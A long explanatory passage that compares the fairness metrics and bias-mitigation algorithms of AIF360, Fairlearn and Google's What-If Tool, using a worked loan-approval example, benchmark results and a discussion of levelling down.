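The What-If Tool gives no single figure for a gap, so it has no sign convention. People used to the other toolkits can misread its percentages. In Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a model is wrong about 18% of the time, which the walkthrough splits into about 10% false positives and 8% false negatives. These are shares of all the people in the test data, whereas a false positive rate (FPR) is a share of the actual negatives. For group A in the example, the false positive percentage is 10% (10 of 100 applicants), while the FPR is 20% (10 of 50 unqualified applicants). For group B, the figures are 6% and 10%.

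A bigger difficulty is how Wexler and colleagues define equal opportunity, one of the tool's fairness settings. Their definition requires similar percentages of correct predictions among the people the model predicts to be positive, which, read literally, means equal precision. The bank's model meets this definition because its precision is 80% in both groups. But it fails the usual test because qualified applicants have an 80% chance of a loan in group A and 60% in group B.

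Weinberger's essay gives both definitions. His fourth expert wants men and women who are good risks to get loans at the same rate, which means equal true positive rates. The fifth expert says her colleague's approach is wrong about approved applicants equally often for each gender, which means equal precision.

The tool's makers almost certainly intended equal true positive rates (TPRs). Wexler and colleagues cite the loan simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues for their definition, which requires identical TPRs. *Fairness*, part of Google's machine-learning course, also uses the TPR. Users who need to be sure can select the equal opportunity setting and look at the confusion matrix for each slice. If true positives divided by actual positives is about the same in every slice, the tool has equalised the TPR. If true positives divided by predicted positives is about the same instead, it has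 equalised precision.

The What-If Tool's equal accuracy setting counts correct approvals and correct refusals together. The bank's model is right about 80 people in group A and 78 in group B, so it nearly passes, even though it refuses qualified applicants in B at twice the rate it does in A. In Google PAIR's walkthrough, the census model is more accurate for women than for men, yet it predicts a high income for 10% of women and 28% of men.

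### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The bank generally can't equalize the error rates and keep precision equal, because the base rates differ.

Precision depends on three things: the base rate, the TPR and the FPR. If p is the base rate, then p × TPR is the share of a group that gets a loan and repays, and (1 − p) × FPR is the share that gets a loan and defaults. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a borrower repays:

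precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

For group A this is (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 1 × 4 = 4. For group B it is (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.6 / 0.1) = ⅔ × 6 = 4. In both groups four borrowers repay for each one who defaults, so precision is 80%. Group B has a lower base rate, so it reaches the same precision only because the bank is stricter with it.

Now suppose the bank gives group B the same TPR (80%) and FPR (20%) as group A. It then lends to 32 of B's 40 qualified applicants and 12 of its 60 unqualified ones. Equalised odds holds, but precision in group B falls to 32 / 44 = 73%. Demographic parity still fails, because the selection rate is 44% in B and 50% in A.

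Precision differs between the groups whenever their TPRs and FPRs are equal but their base rates are not, with two exceptions. If only qualified applicants get loans, precision is 100% in both groups. If only unqualified applicants get loans, it is zero in both.

The conflict can be small. In an example from Google's course, the selection rate is 25% and the TPR is 33% in both the majority and the minority. The base rates are close, at 28% and 25%, and precision differs by only about four percentage points (37.5% and 33.3%). But if 10% of group B were qualified and the bank used group A's error rates, precision in B would be 31%, and most of that group's borrowers would default.

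Bellamy and colleagues cite a related proof about risk scores by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. They also mention the dispute over which metric is right between the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica compared error rates between Black and white defendants, while Northpointe defended its scores by their predictive value. Both could be right about the numbers because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

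Two of AIF360's own metrics can reproduce this disagreement. The average odds difference for the bank's model is −0.15, a clear gap. The average predictive value difference averages the gap in precision with the gap in the false omission rate (the share of refused applicants who would have repaid). The precision gap is zero and the false omission rates are 20% and 23%, so this metric is only 0.01.

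### AIF360's measures for individuals

All the metrics so far compare groups. AIF360 also has measures that start with individuals, and the most direct is consistency, which checks whether similar people get similar predictions. For each person, AIF360 finds the nearest neighbours (five by default), meaning the people whose features are most alike, and compares the person's prediction with the neighbours' average:

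consistency = 1 − average of |own prediction − neighbours' average prediction|

If an applicant gets a loan (1) and three of their five neighbours do too (0.6), the gap for that applicant is 0.4. AIF360 averages these gaps over all applicants and subtracts the result from 1, so a score of 1 means perfect consistency.

A high consistency value can be easy to reach. A bank that refuses everyone has a consistency of 1. So does a bank that refuses everyone in one district, if all the nearest neighbours of people in that district live there too. The user's choice of scale also affects who counts as a neighbour. If income is in dollars and age in years, a $1,000 difference in income outweighs any difference in age unless the user rescales the columns.

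The generalised entropy index comes from the study of income inequality. It asks how unevenly a model distributes benefits, and AIF360 defines each person's benefit as

b = prediction − actual outcome + 1

A correct prediction therefore gives a benefit of 1. An unqualified applicant who gets a loan has a benefit of 2, and a qualified applicant who is left without one has a benefit of 0. If μ is the average benefit and n the number of people, the index is

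GE(α) = 1 / [n × α × (α − 1)] × Σ [(b / μ)^α − 1]

where Σ means the sum over all n people. The parameter α sets how much weight the index gives to different parts of the distribution, and AIF360's default is 2. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so AIF360 uses a separate one, called the Theil index:

Theil = (1 / n) × Σ (b / μ) × ln(b / μ)

The generalised entropy index and the Theil index are both zero when everyone has the same benefit, as with a perfect classifier. In the example, 158 of the 200 applicants have a benefit of 1, 16 have a benefit of 2 and 26 have a benefit of 0. The average benefit is 0.95, the generalised entropy index is 0.115 and the Theil index is 0.168.

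These figures give little information about groups A and B. The overall index depends only on how many errors of each kind the model makes, so it would still be 0.115 if all 26 wrongly refused applicants belonged to group B. The TPR would then be 100% in A and 35% in B. The index also doesn't use applicants' features, so it can't be used to check whether similar applicants were treated similarly.

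AIF360 has a between-group version of the index, which restores the group comparison by replacing each person's benefit with their group's average. In the example, the averages are 1.0 for group A and 0.9 for group B, and the between-group index is 0.0014, about 1% of the total. Moving all the wrongful refusals to group B would raise it ninefold, to 0.0125, which is still small for such a large difference in treatment. Bellamy and colleagues value this family of metrics because one number can cover both individual and group fairness, but ordinary prediction errors can obscure a 20-point gap between groups in that number.

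AIF360 offers a third form, the coefficient of variation. Earlier documentation described the between-group version as two times the square root of the index. The current documentation correctly gives it as the square root of two times the index. The old formula produces values 41% higher, so figures from different versions may not be comparable.

### What the 71 metrics are

The 71 metrics often mentioned in descriptions of AIF360 include fairness metrics, ordinary classification metrics, dataset metrics and distortion metrics, which measure how far a correction algorithm has moved a person's data from the original. Bellamy and colleagues introduce the toolkit with "over 71 bias detection metrics", which encourages readers to assume that it has 71 definitions of fairness. They explain in their section on software testing that the number is the total their test suite computed in 2018.

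The current reference page for the main metrics class in AIF360's original interface lists 72 functions. Thirteen are plain counts, such as the number of false negatives. Seven are second names for other functions. For example, recall and sensitivity are both the TPR, and mean difference is the statistical parity difference. Others are accuracy and similar measures, which show a disparity only if the user compares their values between groups. Fewer than 30 measure a disparity between groups themselves, and many of those are the difference and the ratio of the same rate.

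The reference for AIF360's newer interface gives a more useful count, listing 13 group metrics and five individual ones, a few of them closely related. The selection is still broad, and some of the metrics, such as consistency, have no ready-made equivalent in Fairlearn.

Fairlearn has a shorter list of named fairness metrics, but its `MetricFrame` can compare groups on any performance measure. The function `make_derived_metric` can then package that comparison as a new metric. A hospital could use this to compare the average number of days that patients in each group wait after a wrong prediction.

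### Sampling error

The bank tested only 200 people, and another 200 would have given different figures. The standard approximation for the difference between two proportions gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Gap (A minus B) | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 20 points | 7 to 33 points |
| True positive rate | 20 points | 1 to 39 points |
| False positive rate | 10 points | −3 to 23 points |

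The gap in true positive rates is as large as the gap in selection rates but less certain, because it uses only the 90 qualified applicants. The data are compatible with no gap in false positive rates. Reported alone, an equalised odds difference of 0.20 would look precise, but the true value could plausibly be much smaller or nearly twice as large.

Fairlearn is the only one of the three toolkits with built-in confidence intervals. Version 0.10.0 added bootstrapping to MetricFrame, according to its release notes. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the metric on that sample, repeats this many times and reports the range that contains, say, the middle 95% of the results.

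Fairlearn's default difference is the highest group rate minus the lowest, so it can never be negative. Its interval can't extend below zero even when there is no real gap, which means the usual check of whether the interval includes zero does not work well. It is safer to look at the intervals for each group's rate, or to compute the difference with the groups in a fixed order.

Bootstrapping also fails in very small groups. In Fairlearn's example with 18 people, the FPR of group b is 0%, but the group has only one actual negative. Every new sample that includes this person gives 0%, and a sample without them gives no rate. The interval would therefore have zero width, even though the rate is based on one person. The equalised odds difference in the example is 1.0, the worst possible value, and this 0% is one of the two rates that produce it.

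Splitting the data into many groups also makes it more likely that some gaps will appear by chance. If a bank makes 20 independent comparisons between groups with no real gaps, testing each at the 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant gap. Fairlearn's guide discusses this problem, known as multiple comparisons, and recommends statistical corrections, but it leaves users to find and apply them.

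AIF360's metric functions return a single number without an interval. In their own experiments, Bellamy and colleagues dealt with this by randomly splitting each dataset into training, validation and test data 25 times and plotting the mean result with one standard deviation on each side. The fairness metrics varied much more than accuracy. They varied most in German Credit, which has 1,000 records, compared with 45,222 in Adult. AIF360 users can copy this procedure, but they have to write the loop themselves. The resulting range is not a true confidence interval, because the 25 test sets share many of the same people.

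The What-If Tool shows the number of people in each slice but no confidence intervals. In its walkthrough, Google PAIR advises checking a chosen threshold on a larger test set. TensorFlow's *Evaluating Models with the Fairness Indicators Dashboard* lists confidence intervals among the features of Fairness Indicators, a separate tool that Google designed for much larger datasets.

### Choosing a metric

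Fairlearn gives the most detailed advice of the three. Its guide ties each metric to an assumption about the data. Demographic parity makes sense if the data misrepresent people, or if the data are accurate but record an unjust situation. For example, police records may correctly show more arrests in a district that the police patrol more heavily. If the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, equalised odds suits cases where false positives and false negatives matter about equally, and equal opportunity is a better fit where false positives do much less harm.

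Suppose the bank pursues demographic parity by approving 20 refused applicants from group B at random, which raises the group's selection rate to 50%. On average, fewer than five of them would be qualified, and about 43% of B's borrowers would default, against 20% of A's. Fairlearn's documentation quotes a warning from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that careless selection from one group creates a bad track record, which can later seem to justify treating that group worse.

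Error rates have the opposite weakness, because they are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose that ten of group B's refused applicants are qualified but the bank's records list them as unqualified. B's true TPR is then 24 / 50 = 48%, and the gap with group A is 32 percentage points. AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool would all still show a gap of 20 points.

Fairlearn's guide also warns against treating any cut-off as proof of fairness, in particular the four-fifths threshold from US employment rules, which people often apply to the demographic parity ratio.

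More generally, Bellamy and colleagues advise AIF360 users to choose a metric based on their knowledge of the subject and their "worldview", an idea from a 2016 paper by Friedler and two co-authors. A user who believes that groups A and B are equally creditworthy will see the base rates of 50% and 40% as a flaw in the data and want equal selection rates, while one who believes the base rates reflect a real difference has more reason to compare errors.

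The choice of metric doesn't always matter much in practice. In Bellamy and colleagues' experiment on the Adult dataset with race as the protected attribute, disparate impact, statistical parity difference, average odds difference and equal opportunity difference seemed to be correlated across models and corrections. Still, early versions of AIF360's web demonstration asked users to pick one of up to five metrics, which overwhelmed even testers who knew AI well, so IBM changed the design to show all five at once.

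Google's *Fairness* course teaches learners to start with the goal, such as equal representation or equal opportunity. In the What-If Tool, users specify a cost ratio, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative, which the tool takes into account when it sets thresholds. Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds* gives the example of a model that decides whether a patient needs intensive care. A false negative can endanger the patient's life, while a false positive leads to a large unnecessary bill.

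The user also has to decide whose losses to count. With Wattenberg and colleagues' figures, the bank loses $700 when a borrower defaults and $300 when it refuses someone who would have repaid, a cost ratio of about 2.3. The model's mistakes then cost the bank $10,000 in group A and $9,000 in group B. But if a wrongful refusal hurts an applicant twice as much as an unaffordable loan does, the cost ratio is 0.5. With a wrongful refusal counted as 1 and an unaffordable loan as 0.5, the harm is greater in group B, at 19 compared with 15 in group A.

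## How each toolkit tries to reduce unfairness

When a bank finds a gap between groups, AIF360 and Fairlearn can give it a corrected dataset, a newly trained model or a new set of decisions. The What-If Tool can only suggest new thresholds. The examples below use the bank from the last section, which approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, although 50% of A and 40% of B are qualified.

### The algorithms on offer

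AIF360 still has all nine of its algorithms from 2018, and *Algorithms*, the reference page for its original interface, lists five newer ones. Four of the newer algorithms work during training, including two from Fairlearn. The fifth, deterministic reranking, produces ranked lists, such as a shortlist of job candidates, and checks how each group is represented in them.

The newer interface has ten algorithms: five of the original nine, the two from Fairlearn, and three that the older interface lacks. Two of these three, SenSeI and SenSR, are designed for individual fairness. They train a model to treat two people alike if they differ only in ways connected with the protected attribute. Version 0.6.0 added both (AIF360, 2024). The two interfaces together offer 17 algorithms, but the recommended interface lacks some useful ones, such as optimised pre-processing, which did well in IBM's own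 tests.

Fairlearn has six methods for reducing unfairness, if its adversarial classifier and regressor count as one. The newest, the prototype representation learner, was added in version 0.13.0 in October 2025. The change list for version 0.14.0, released in June 2026, includes a fix to that learner but no new method.

| Stage | AIF360 | Fairlearn | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | 2018: reweighing, optimised pre-processing, learning fair representations, disparate impact remover. Later: fair data adaptation | Correlation remover, prototype representation learner | None |
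| In-processing | 2018: adversarial debiasing, prejudice remover. Later: rich subgroup fairness, meta-algorithm, exponentiated gradient, grid search, SenSeI, SenSR | Exponentiated gradient, grid search, adversarial classifier and regressor | None |
| Post-processing | 2018: equalised odds, calibrated equalised odds, reject option classification. Later: deterministic reranking | Threshold optimizer | Five threshold strategies |

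Delaney and colleagues point out that most of AIF360's methods come with a fixed definition of fairness, while Fairlearn's smaller set lets users choose among several. Users of Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient, for example, can choose demographic parity, equalised odds, or equal true positive, false positive or overall error rates. AIF360's metrics work straight away, but some of its algorithms are harder to install because they need extra packages. According to AIF360's installation guide, the required versions of these packages may conflict with a user's other projects.

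### Changing the data

Reweighing leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. The weight depends on a person's group and recorded outcome:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. Suppose the bank's training data have the same make-up as its 200 test cases. Half the people are in group B and 45% of everyone is qualified, so qualified members of B would make up 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the records if group and outcome were unrelated. Their actual share is 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.225 / 0.20 = 1.125.

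| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 50 | 0.900 | 45 |
| Group A, unqualified | 50 | 1.100 | 55 |
| Group B, qualified | 40 | 1.125 | 45 |
| Group B, unqualified | 60 | 0.917 | 55 |

After weighting, 45% of each group is qualified. The bank then retrains its model, and a mistake about a qualified member of B counts 25% more than the same mistake about a qualified member of A. The model must be one that can be trained with weights, as many standard ones can. The bank needs to know people's groups to compute the weights, but not to decide on new applications.

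Reweighing corrects the base rates in the data, but the unfairness may have another source. If both groups had the same base rate, every weight would be 1 and the method would change nothing. The blue and orange applicants in the first loan example were equally creditworthy, so reweighing would not have reduced the gap in their true positive rates. In the present example, the base rates differ by 10 points and the selection rates by 20, but the formula doesn't use the selection rates. The bank therefore has to measure the new model's selection rate gap after training.

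AIF360's other pre-processing methods alter the records themselves. The disparate impact remover shifts feature values so that the groups look more alike, but keeps everyone's rank within their own group. Optimised pre-processing changes features and labels at random, with limits on how much any one person's record can change.

Fairlearn's correlation remover fits a linear regression that predicts each non-sensitive feature from the sensitive one, and keeps only the part that the regression can't explain. With two groups, this gives both the same average for each feature. If groups A and B are equally large and have average incomes of $50,000 and $40,000, the method subtracts $5,000 from every income in A and adds $5,000 to every income in B. A setting called alpha controls the strength of the adjustment. At 0.5, the incomes move by $2,500 and half the gap remains.

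Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide warns that the method removes only linear relationships. Incomes in B might still be more spread out than those in A, and a decision tree could use very high and very low incomes as a sign of membership in B. According to the guide, the method is therefore likely to suit linear models best. The bank must also know each new applicant's group to adjust their income, a practical drawback that is unusual for pre-processing.

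The prototype representation learner avoids that requirement. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, another chapter of Hilde Weerts's online textbook, describes a prototype as an artificial instance. The learner creates a small number of these and replaces each person's features with a set of numbers that show how close the person is to each one. With two prototypes, Fairlearn's default, an applicant might become (0.8, 0.2). The learner chooses the prototypes by minimizing a sum of three terms:

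loss = w₁ × reconstruction error + w₂ × classification error + w₃ × demographic parity gap

The reconstruction error measures how much of the original data is lost, and the user sets the three weights. According to Fairlearn's reference page, the trained learner needs only an applicant's ordinary features, but if users forget to supply the sensitive feature during training, the learner drops the fairness term and continues training, which they may not expect. The method comes from a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues, and AIF360 has had a version since 2018 under the name "learning fair representations".

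### Exponentiated gradient

Exponentiated gradient is Fairlearn's most general method, and it works with almost any model that accepts weighted data. It treats the ordinary training procedure as a black box and calls it again and again with different weights. Suppose the bank wants demographic parity. In a simplified version with one penalty λ, the algorithm looks for a model that minimizes

error rate + λ × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B)

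The algorithm starts with a small λ, trains a model and measures the gap between A's and B's selection rates. If A's rate is still too far above B's, it multiplies λ by a factor that grows with the gap and trains again.

The penalty can enter the training data because it amounts to a fee on each decision. Every approval in A now costs something extra, and every approval in B earns a discount. For each person, the algorithm adds up the cost of a yes and the cost of a no, uses the cheaper answer as the training label and uses the difference between the two as the weight. With a mistake costing 1, two sizes of fee give these results:

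| | Fee of 0.2: label and weight | Fee of 1.2: label and weight |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | Yes, 0.8 | No, 0.2 |
| Group A, unqualified | No, 1.2 | No, 2.2 |
| Group B, qualified | Yes, 1.2 | Yes, 2.2 |
| Group B, unqualified | No, 0.8 | Yes, 0.2 |

With a penalty of 0.2, the effect is similar to reweighing. With a penalty of 1.2, the algorithm also changes labels, which trains the model to reject some qualified people in group A and accept some unqualified people in group B. Unlike reweighing, the algorithm responds to the model's predictions, so it can continue until the gap between the groups in the training data is as small as the user specified.

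The result is a collection of models, and the software picks one at random for each prediction. This randomness makes it possible to meet the target exactly. For example, if one model favours A by 3 points and another favours B by 1 point, using the first a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time gives an average gap of zero. But an applicant who applies twice with the same details may get two different answers. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* page says so, and adds that users can look up the probabilities. Grid search, a simpler related method, avoids this random choice by training one model for each penalty in a list and keeping the best one.

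Neither method needs to know a new applicant's group, but both need a lot of training. Delaney and colleagues found that training Fairlearn on a laptop with the Adult census data took 20 seconds for two groups and 47 seconds for five.

Comparing the two toolkits on this method would not mean much, because AIF360's version is a wrapper around Fairlearn's code. Fairlearn users have the extra option of applying the constraint separately within bands of a control feature, available since version 0.6.0 according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn*. The bank could then require equal selection rates among high earners and among low earners without requiring them overall.

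### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two neural networks against each other. The predictor estimates whether an applicant will repay, and the adversary predicts the applicant's group from that estimate alone. After each round, training adjusts the adversary to predict the group more accurately, and adjusts the predictor to estimate repayment more accurately while making the adversary less accurate. If the adversary finally does no better than chance, the predictions carry no usable information about the group, and demographic parity holds.

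The adversary can use the bank's decisions to predict which group an applicant belongs to. Of the 80 people who get loans, 50 are in A, and of the 120 who don't, 70 are in B. If the adversary predicts A for every approval and B for every refusal, it is correct for 120 of the 200 people, or 60%. If the bank approved both groups at the same rate, the adversary would be correct about half the time.

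For equalised odds, the adversary also receives data on whether each person repaid. From this alone, it can predict the group correctly 55% of the time, because more people are qualified in A. Adding the bank's decisions raises its accuracy to 60%. The predictor is trained to remove only the extra five percentage points.

Adversarial debiasing requires training from scratch, but only the adversary uses information about a person's group, so the finished predictor doesn't need it. AIF360's version needs TensorFlow. Fairlearn's also works with PyTorch, supports both demographic parity and equalised odds, and has a variant for predicting numbers. AIF360 also offers the prejudice remover, which adds a penalty for discrimination to the training objective. Bellamy and colleagues suggest that AIF360 users choose adversarial debiasing over the prejudice remover because the latter works only with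 models that allow such a penalty.

There is some evidence that adversarial training can do little to reduce unfairness, or even increase it. Delaney and colleagues tested a related method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. For attributes that depend strongly on sex, such as a receding hairline, the adversary reduced the gap in true positive rates only from 26 points to 25. For attributes that people label inconsistently, such as "big lips", the gap rose from 22 to 29. The adversary was applied to the network's internal representation of a photograph instead of its final prediction, so the results are little evidence of how AIF360 or Fairlearn would perform on a table of loan applicants.

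### Separate thresholds for each group

All three toolkits can set a different cut-off score for each group. This works without retraining the model, so a bank that buys its scores from someone else can also do it. It does require knowing each new applicant's group.

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer goes through these steps when the user asks for equal true positive rates:

1. For each group, compute the true positive rate and the accuracy at every possible threshold.
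2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid (1,000 steps by default) of possible true positive rates.
3. At each point on the grid, find the best accuracy that each group can reach, and average these figures according to the groups' sizes.
4. Choose the point with the highest average.

Sometimes no single threshold produces the chosen rate. Group A has 50 qualified people, so its rate changes in steps of 2 points, while B's changes in steps of 2.5. To reach 77% in both, the optimizer has to switch at random between two thresholds in each group.

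Fairlearn's guide uses the example of a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For women, the optimizer uses a threshold of 0.110 about 63% of the time and 0.096 the rest of the time. For men, it nearly always uses 0.104 and otherwise uses 0.099. A woman with a score of 0.100 therefore has a 37% chance of a positive prediction, while a man with the same score has a 0.2% chance.

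According to the guide, exact parity can greatly reduce accuracy. Fairlearn *v0.13.0* partly addresses this by adding a tolerance that lets users accept a small gap. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bank could accept true positive rates of 78% and 73%. The tolerance does not work for equalised odds, but a separate library from the research group Social Foundations allows relaxed equalised odds. ThresholdOptimizer also does not accept control features, so a bank that wants parity within income bands has to use one of the training methods.

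By default, ThresholdOptimizer retrains the model before it sets thresholds, but users can turn this off with the `prefit` option. Delaney and colleagues write that Fairlearn does not support using validation data (records held back from training) to choose thresholds. However, a user can train the model on one part of the data, set `prefit` to true and fit the thresholds on another part.

AIF360's reject option classification has nearly the same effect. It defines a band of uncertain scores around the cut-off. Within that band, it gives the favourable outcome to the unprivileged group and the unfavourable one to the privileged group. If the cut-off is 0.5 and the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, an applicant from B with a score of 0.42 gets a loan and one from A with 0.58 doesn't. In practice, the threshold is 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A.

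The toolkit's two equalised odds methods instead change some decisions at random, with probabilities computed from each group's error rates. Bellamy and colleagues say in their guidance that users may prefer reject option classification because it always gives the same answer to the same applicant.

In the What-If Tool, users can drag each group's threshold by hand or let the software choose it. The online summary *What-If Tool* lists five strategies. "Group unaware" keeps one threshold for everyone, and "group threshold" sets a separate one for each group to make up for historical bias. The other three search for thresholds that achieve demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal accuracy.

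For demographic parity, the What-If Tool tries thresholds for one group from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, looks for thresholds that give the other groups the same selection rate, and keeps the set with the fewest mistakes. The user immediately sees the effect on each group's confusion matrix. Wexler and colleagues intended this for trying out ideas on small datasets before anyone changes the training data or the model. A bank that wants to use the thresholds has to write them into its own system.

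The Philadelphia Fed, part of the US central bank, studied how such thresholds might affect lending. It found that applicants from low- and moderate-income areas have less access to credit, even when lenders use more sophisticated models. Lowering the required credit score in those areas can make access more equal among creditworthy applicants, but at a cost to both lenders and borrowers. Lenders must also use sensitive information, in this case the applicant's neighbourhood, which raises legal questions in many countries.

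### What the methods require

| Method | Toolkit | New training? | Group of each new applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | AIF360 | Yes | No |
| Correlation remover | Fairlearn | Yes | Yes |
| Prototype representation learner | Fairlearn | Yes | No |
| Exponentiated gradient | Both libraries | Yes, many times | No |
| Adversarial debiasing | Both libraries | Yes | No |
| Separate thresholds | All three | No | Yes |

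A "no" in the last column applies only if the model does not use the protected attribute as a feature. Every method needs the attribute at some stage, so none of them helps an organisation that has never recorded it.

OxonFair, the rival toolkit by Delaney and colleagues, can set thresholds without knowing a new applicant's group. A second classifier guesses the group, and OxonFair sets a threshold for each guessed group to shrink the gap between the true groups. On the COMPAS data, with three racial groups, this reduced the gap in selection rates from 15 to 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. The target was 2.5 points on the training data. Delaney and colleagues attribute the instability of the result to the smallest group having only 350 people in the test data.

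### How well the corrections work

Bellamy and colleagues ran the first large comparison of AIF360's algorithms for their 2018 paper. They applied all nine to the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets and trained logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks. They split the data randomly 25 times, each time using 50% for training, 20% for choosing a threshold and 30% for testing. They judged the results by four fairness metrics and by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

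On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimised pre-processing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification improved fairness considerably but reduced accuracy a good deal. The two equalised odds methods hardly changed fairness or accuracy. Results on COMPAS were more mixed, though reweighing and reject option classification still did well. Bellamy and colleagues recommended reweighing or optimised pre-processing to anyone who can change the data. They recommended reject option classification, which they called "brittle", to those who can't.

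This comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it predates AIF360's later algorithms. The disparate impact remover and adversarial debiasing also used differently prepared data, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the other algorithms. IBM's team was also testing its own implementations.

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues repeated much of the Adult set-up with random forests, comparing OxonFair with Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient and all of AIF360's group methods. They divided race into white and everyone else because AIF360's methods needed two groups. Among the older methods, only reject option classification aimed at balanced accuracy. When the researchers moved the thresholds of the other corrected models to improve balanced accuracy, fairness got worse. A bank that corrects its model and later adjusts the threshold for business reasons can therefore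 undo part of the correction.

Their more serious finding concerns overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its training data. Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient measures gaps on the training data. If a model gets every training case right, its true positive rate there is 100% in every group, so the algorithm finds no gap to correct. Delaney and colleagues produced this situation by using common models with their default settings:

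| Model and data | TPR gap in training, Fairlearn | TPR gap in test, Fairlearn | TPR gap in test, OxonFair | Test accuracy, Fairlearn and OxonFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0 points | 8.8 points | 1.1 points | 81% and 81% |
| Random forest, Adult | 0 points | 7.5 points | 3.3 points | 86% and 86% |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 0 points | 11.8 points | 2.9 points | 89% and 87% |

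OxonFair did better because it sets thresholds on validation data. The comparison somewhat favors OxonFair, because careful tuning can prevent overfitting on tabular data, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, and because they created the unfairness in the heart attack data by removing half of the men without complications. Still, many users keep the default settings, and they would see a perfect fairness score in training.

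When the models don't overfit, Fairlearn and OxonFair perform similarly. With XGBoost on the Adult dataset and demographic parity as the goal, both reached 86.9% accuracy with two groups, leaving gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 points respectively. Fairlearn left the smaller gap with three groups (0.7 points against 2.1), and OxonFair did with five (1.9 against 3.8). Delaney and colleagues, who developed OxonFair and so had no reason to favor Fairlearn, conclude that OxonFair is "largely comparable with Fairlearn" on simple tables when the user wants accuracy and a standard metric.

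Fairlearn's algorithms come with mathematical guarantees about how close they can bring a metric to zero, but Fairlearn's guide warns that these guarantees do not make the results fair.

### Making one group worse off

Parity is a statement about the difference between groups, and a bank can remove a difference by treating the better-off group worse. Critics call this levelling down. The bank's own figures show how it can happen. Suppose the bank asks for equalised odds and the software can see only the yes-or-no decisions, as in AIF360's equalised odds post-processing. Random changes to the decisions are the only means available, and the best solution is to cancel about 22% of A's approvals and to approve about 6% of B's refusals:

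| | Before | After (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified in A who get a loan | 40 of 50 (80%) | 31 of 50 (62.5%) |
| Qualified in B who get a loan | 24 of 40 (60%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Unqualified in A who get a loan | 10 of 50 (20%) | 8 of 50 (15.6%) |
| Unqualified in B who get a loan | 6 of 60 (10%) | 9 of 60 (15.6%) |

Equalised odds now holds. One more qualified person in B has a loan, nine fewer in A do, and accuracy has dropped from 79% to about 75%.

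Fairlearn's guide includes a similar example with real data. The model that predicts hospital readmissions works better for Asian patients than for other groups, so ThresholdOptimizer has to make it worse for them to reach equalised odds. It replaces the score-based prediction for 44.5% of Asian patients with a random one, which is positive 51.1% of the time. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score therefore has a 23% chance of a positive prediction, and one with the highest possible score has only a 78% chance. The guide uses the term "leveling down" and warns that such random predictions are unacceptable in some settings.

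Delaney and colleagues argue that levelling down follows from what the software optimises. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model with equal rates, whether that means helping one group or harming the other. Three of the five researchers had already argued against levelling down in a 2023 paper, which strongly advises against enforcing equalised odds in practice. When software moves thresholds to meet equalised odds, the worst-off group does better on one kind of error and worse on the other, while the remaining groups may do worse on both.

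Their alternative is to set a minimum. A hospital using a model to detect cancer can require it to find at least 70% of the cases in every group, then look for the most accurate model that meets this condition. In a test on 26 attributes in the CelebA photographs, they required a true positive rate of at least 90% for both men and women. OxonFair's accuracy was 81.8%, against 77.6% for an ordinary model whose single threshold they lowered until it met the same requirement. OxonFair also has an option that lets a group's selection rate rise but not fall.

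A minimum doesn't stop a group's rate from falling. If the hospital asks for 60% and the model already finds 85% of the cases in one group, the software may lower that figure if doing so raises overall accuracy. Raising rates can also do harm. Suppose the bank wanted to raise B's true positive rate to A's 80% and again had only the yes-or-no decisions. It would have to approve half of B's refused applicants at random, 8 of them qualified and 27 unqualified. With scores it could choose much better, but it would still normally make more bad loans, which hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

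Oracle responded to this criticism in April 2024 by changing the bias mitigation in its Guardian AI library to avoid solutions that make outcomes worse for any group. Fairlearn has long had a similar option, bounded group loss, for models that predict a number. It caps each group's average error without requiring the groups' errors to be equal. By contrast, AIF360's reject option classification takes favourable outcomes away from the privileged group by design.

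Whether it is wrong to take something from the better-off group depends partly on whether anyone else can use it. In the equalised odds example, most of the loans that A loses go to nobody. But if a clinic has 40 appointments for every 100 patients, an appointment that one group loses can go to another. Delaney and colleagues show that under a fixed limit like this, maximizing the true positive rate of the worst-off group leads to equal true positive rates in all groups. The clinic therefore achieves equal opportunity even if it aimed only to help the group that the model served worst.

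## Charts, explanations and what-if questions

Metrics and corrections deal with whole groups. A loan officer may also want to know why the model rejected one applicant, or whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision. Google built the What-If Tool for such questions. AIF360 and Fairlearn also have explanations and charts, but most of them are about the metrics.

### The three tabs

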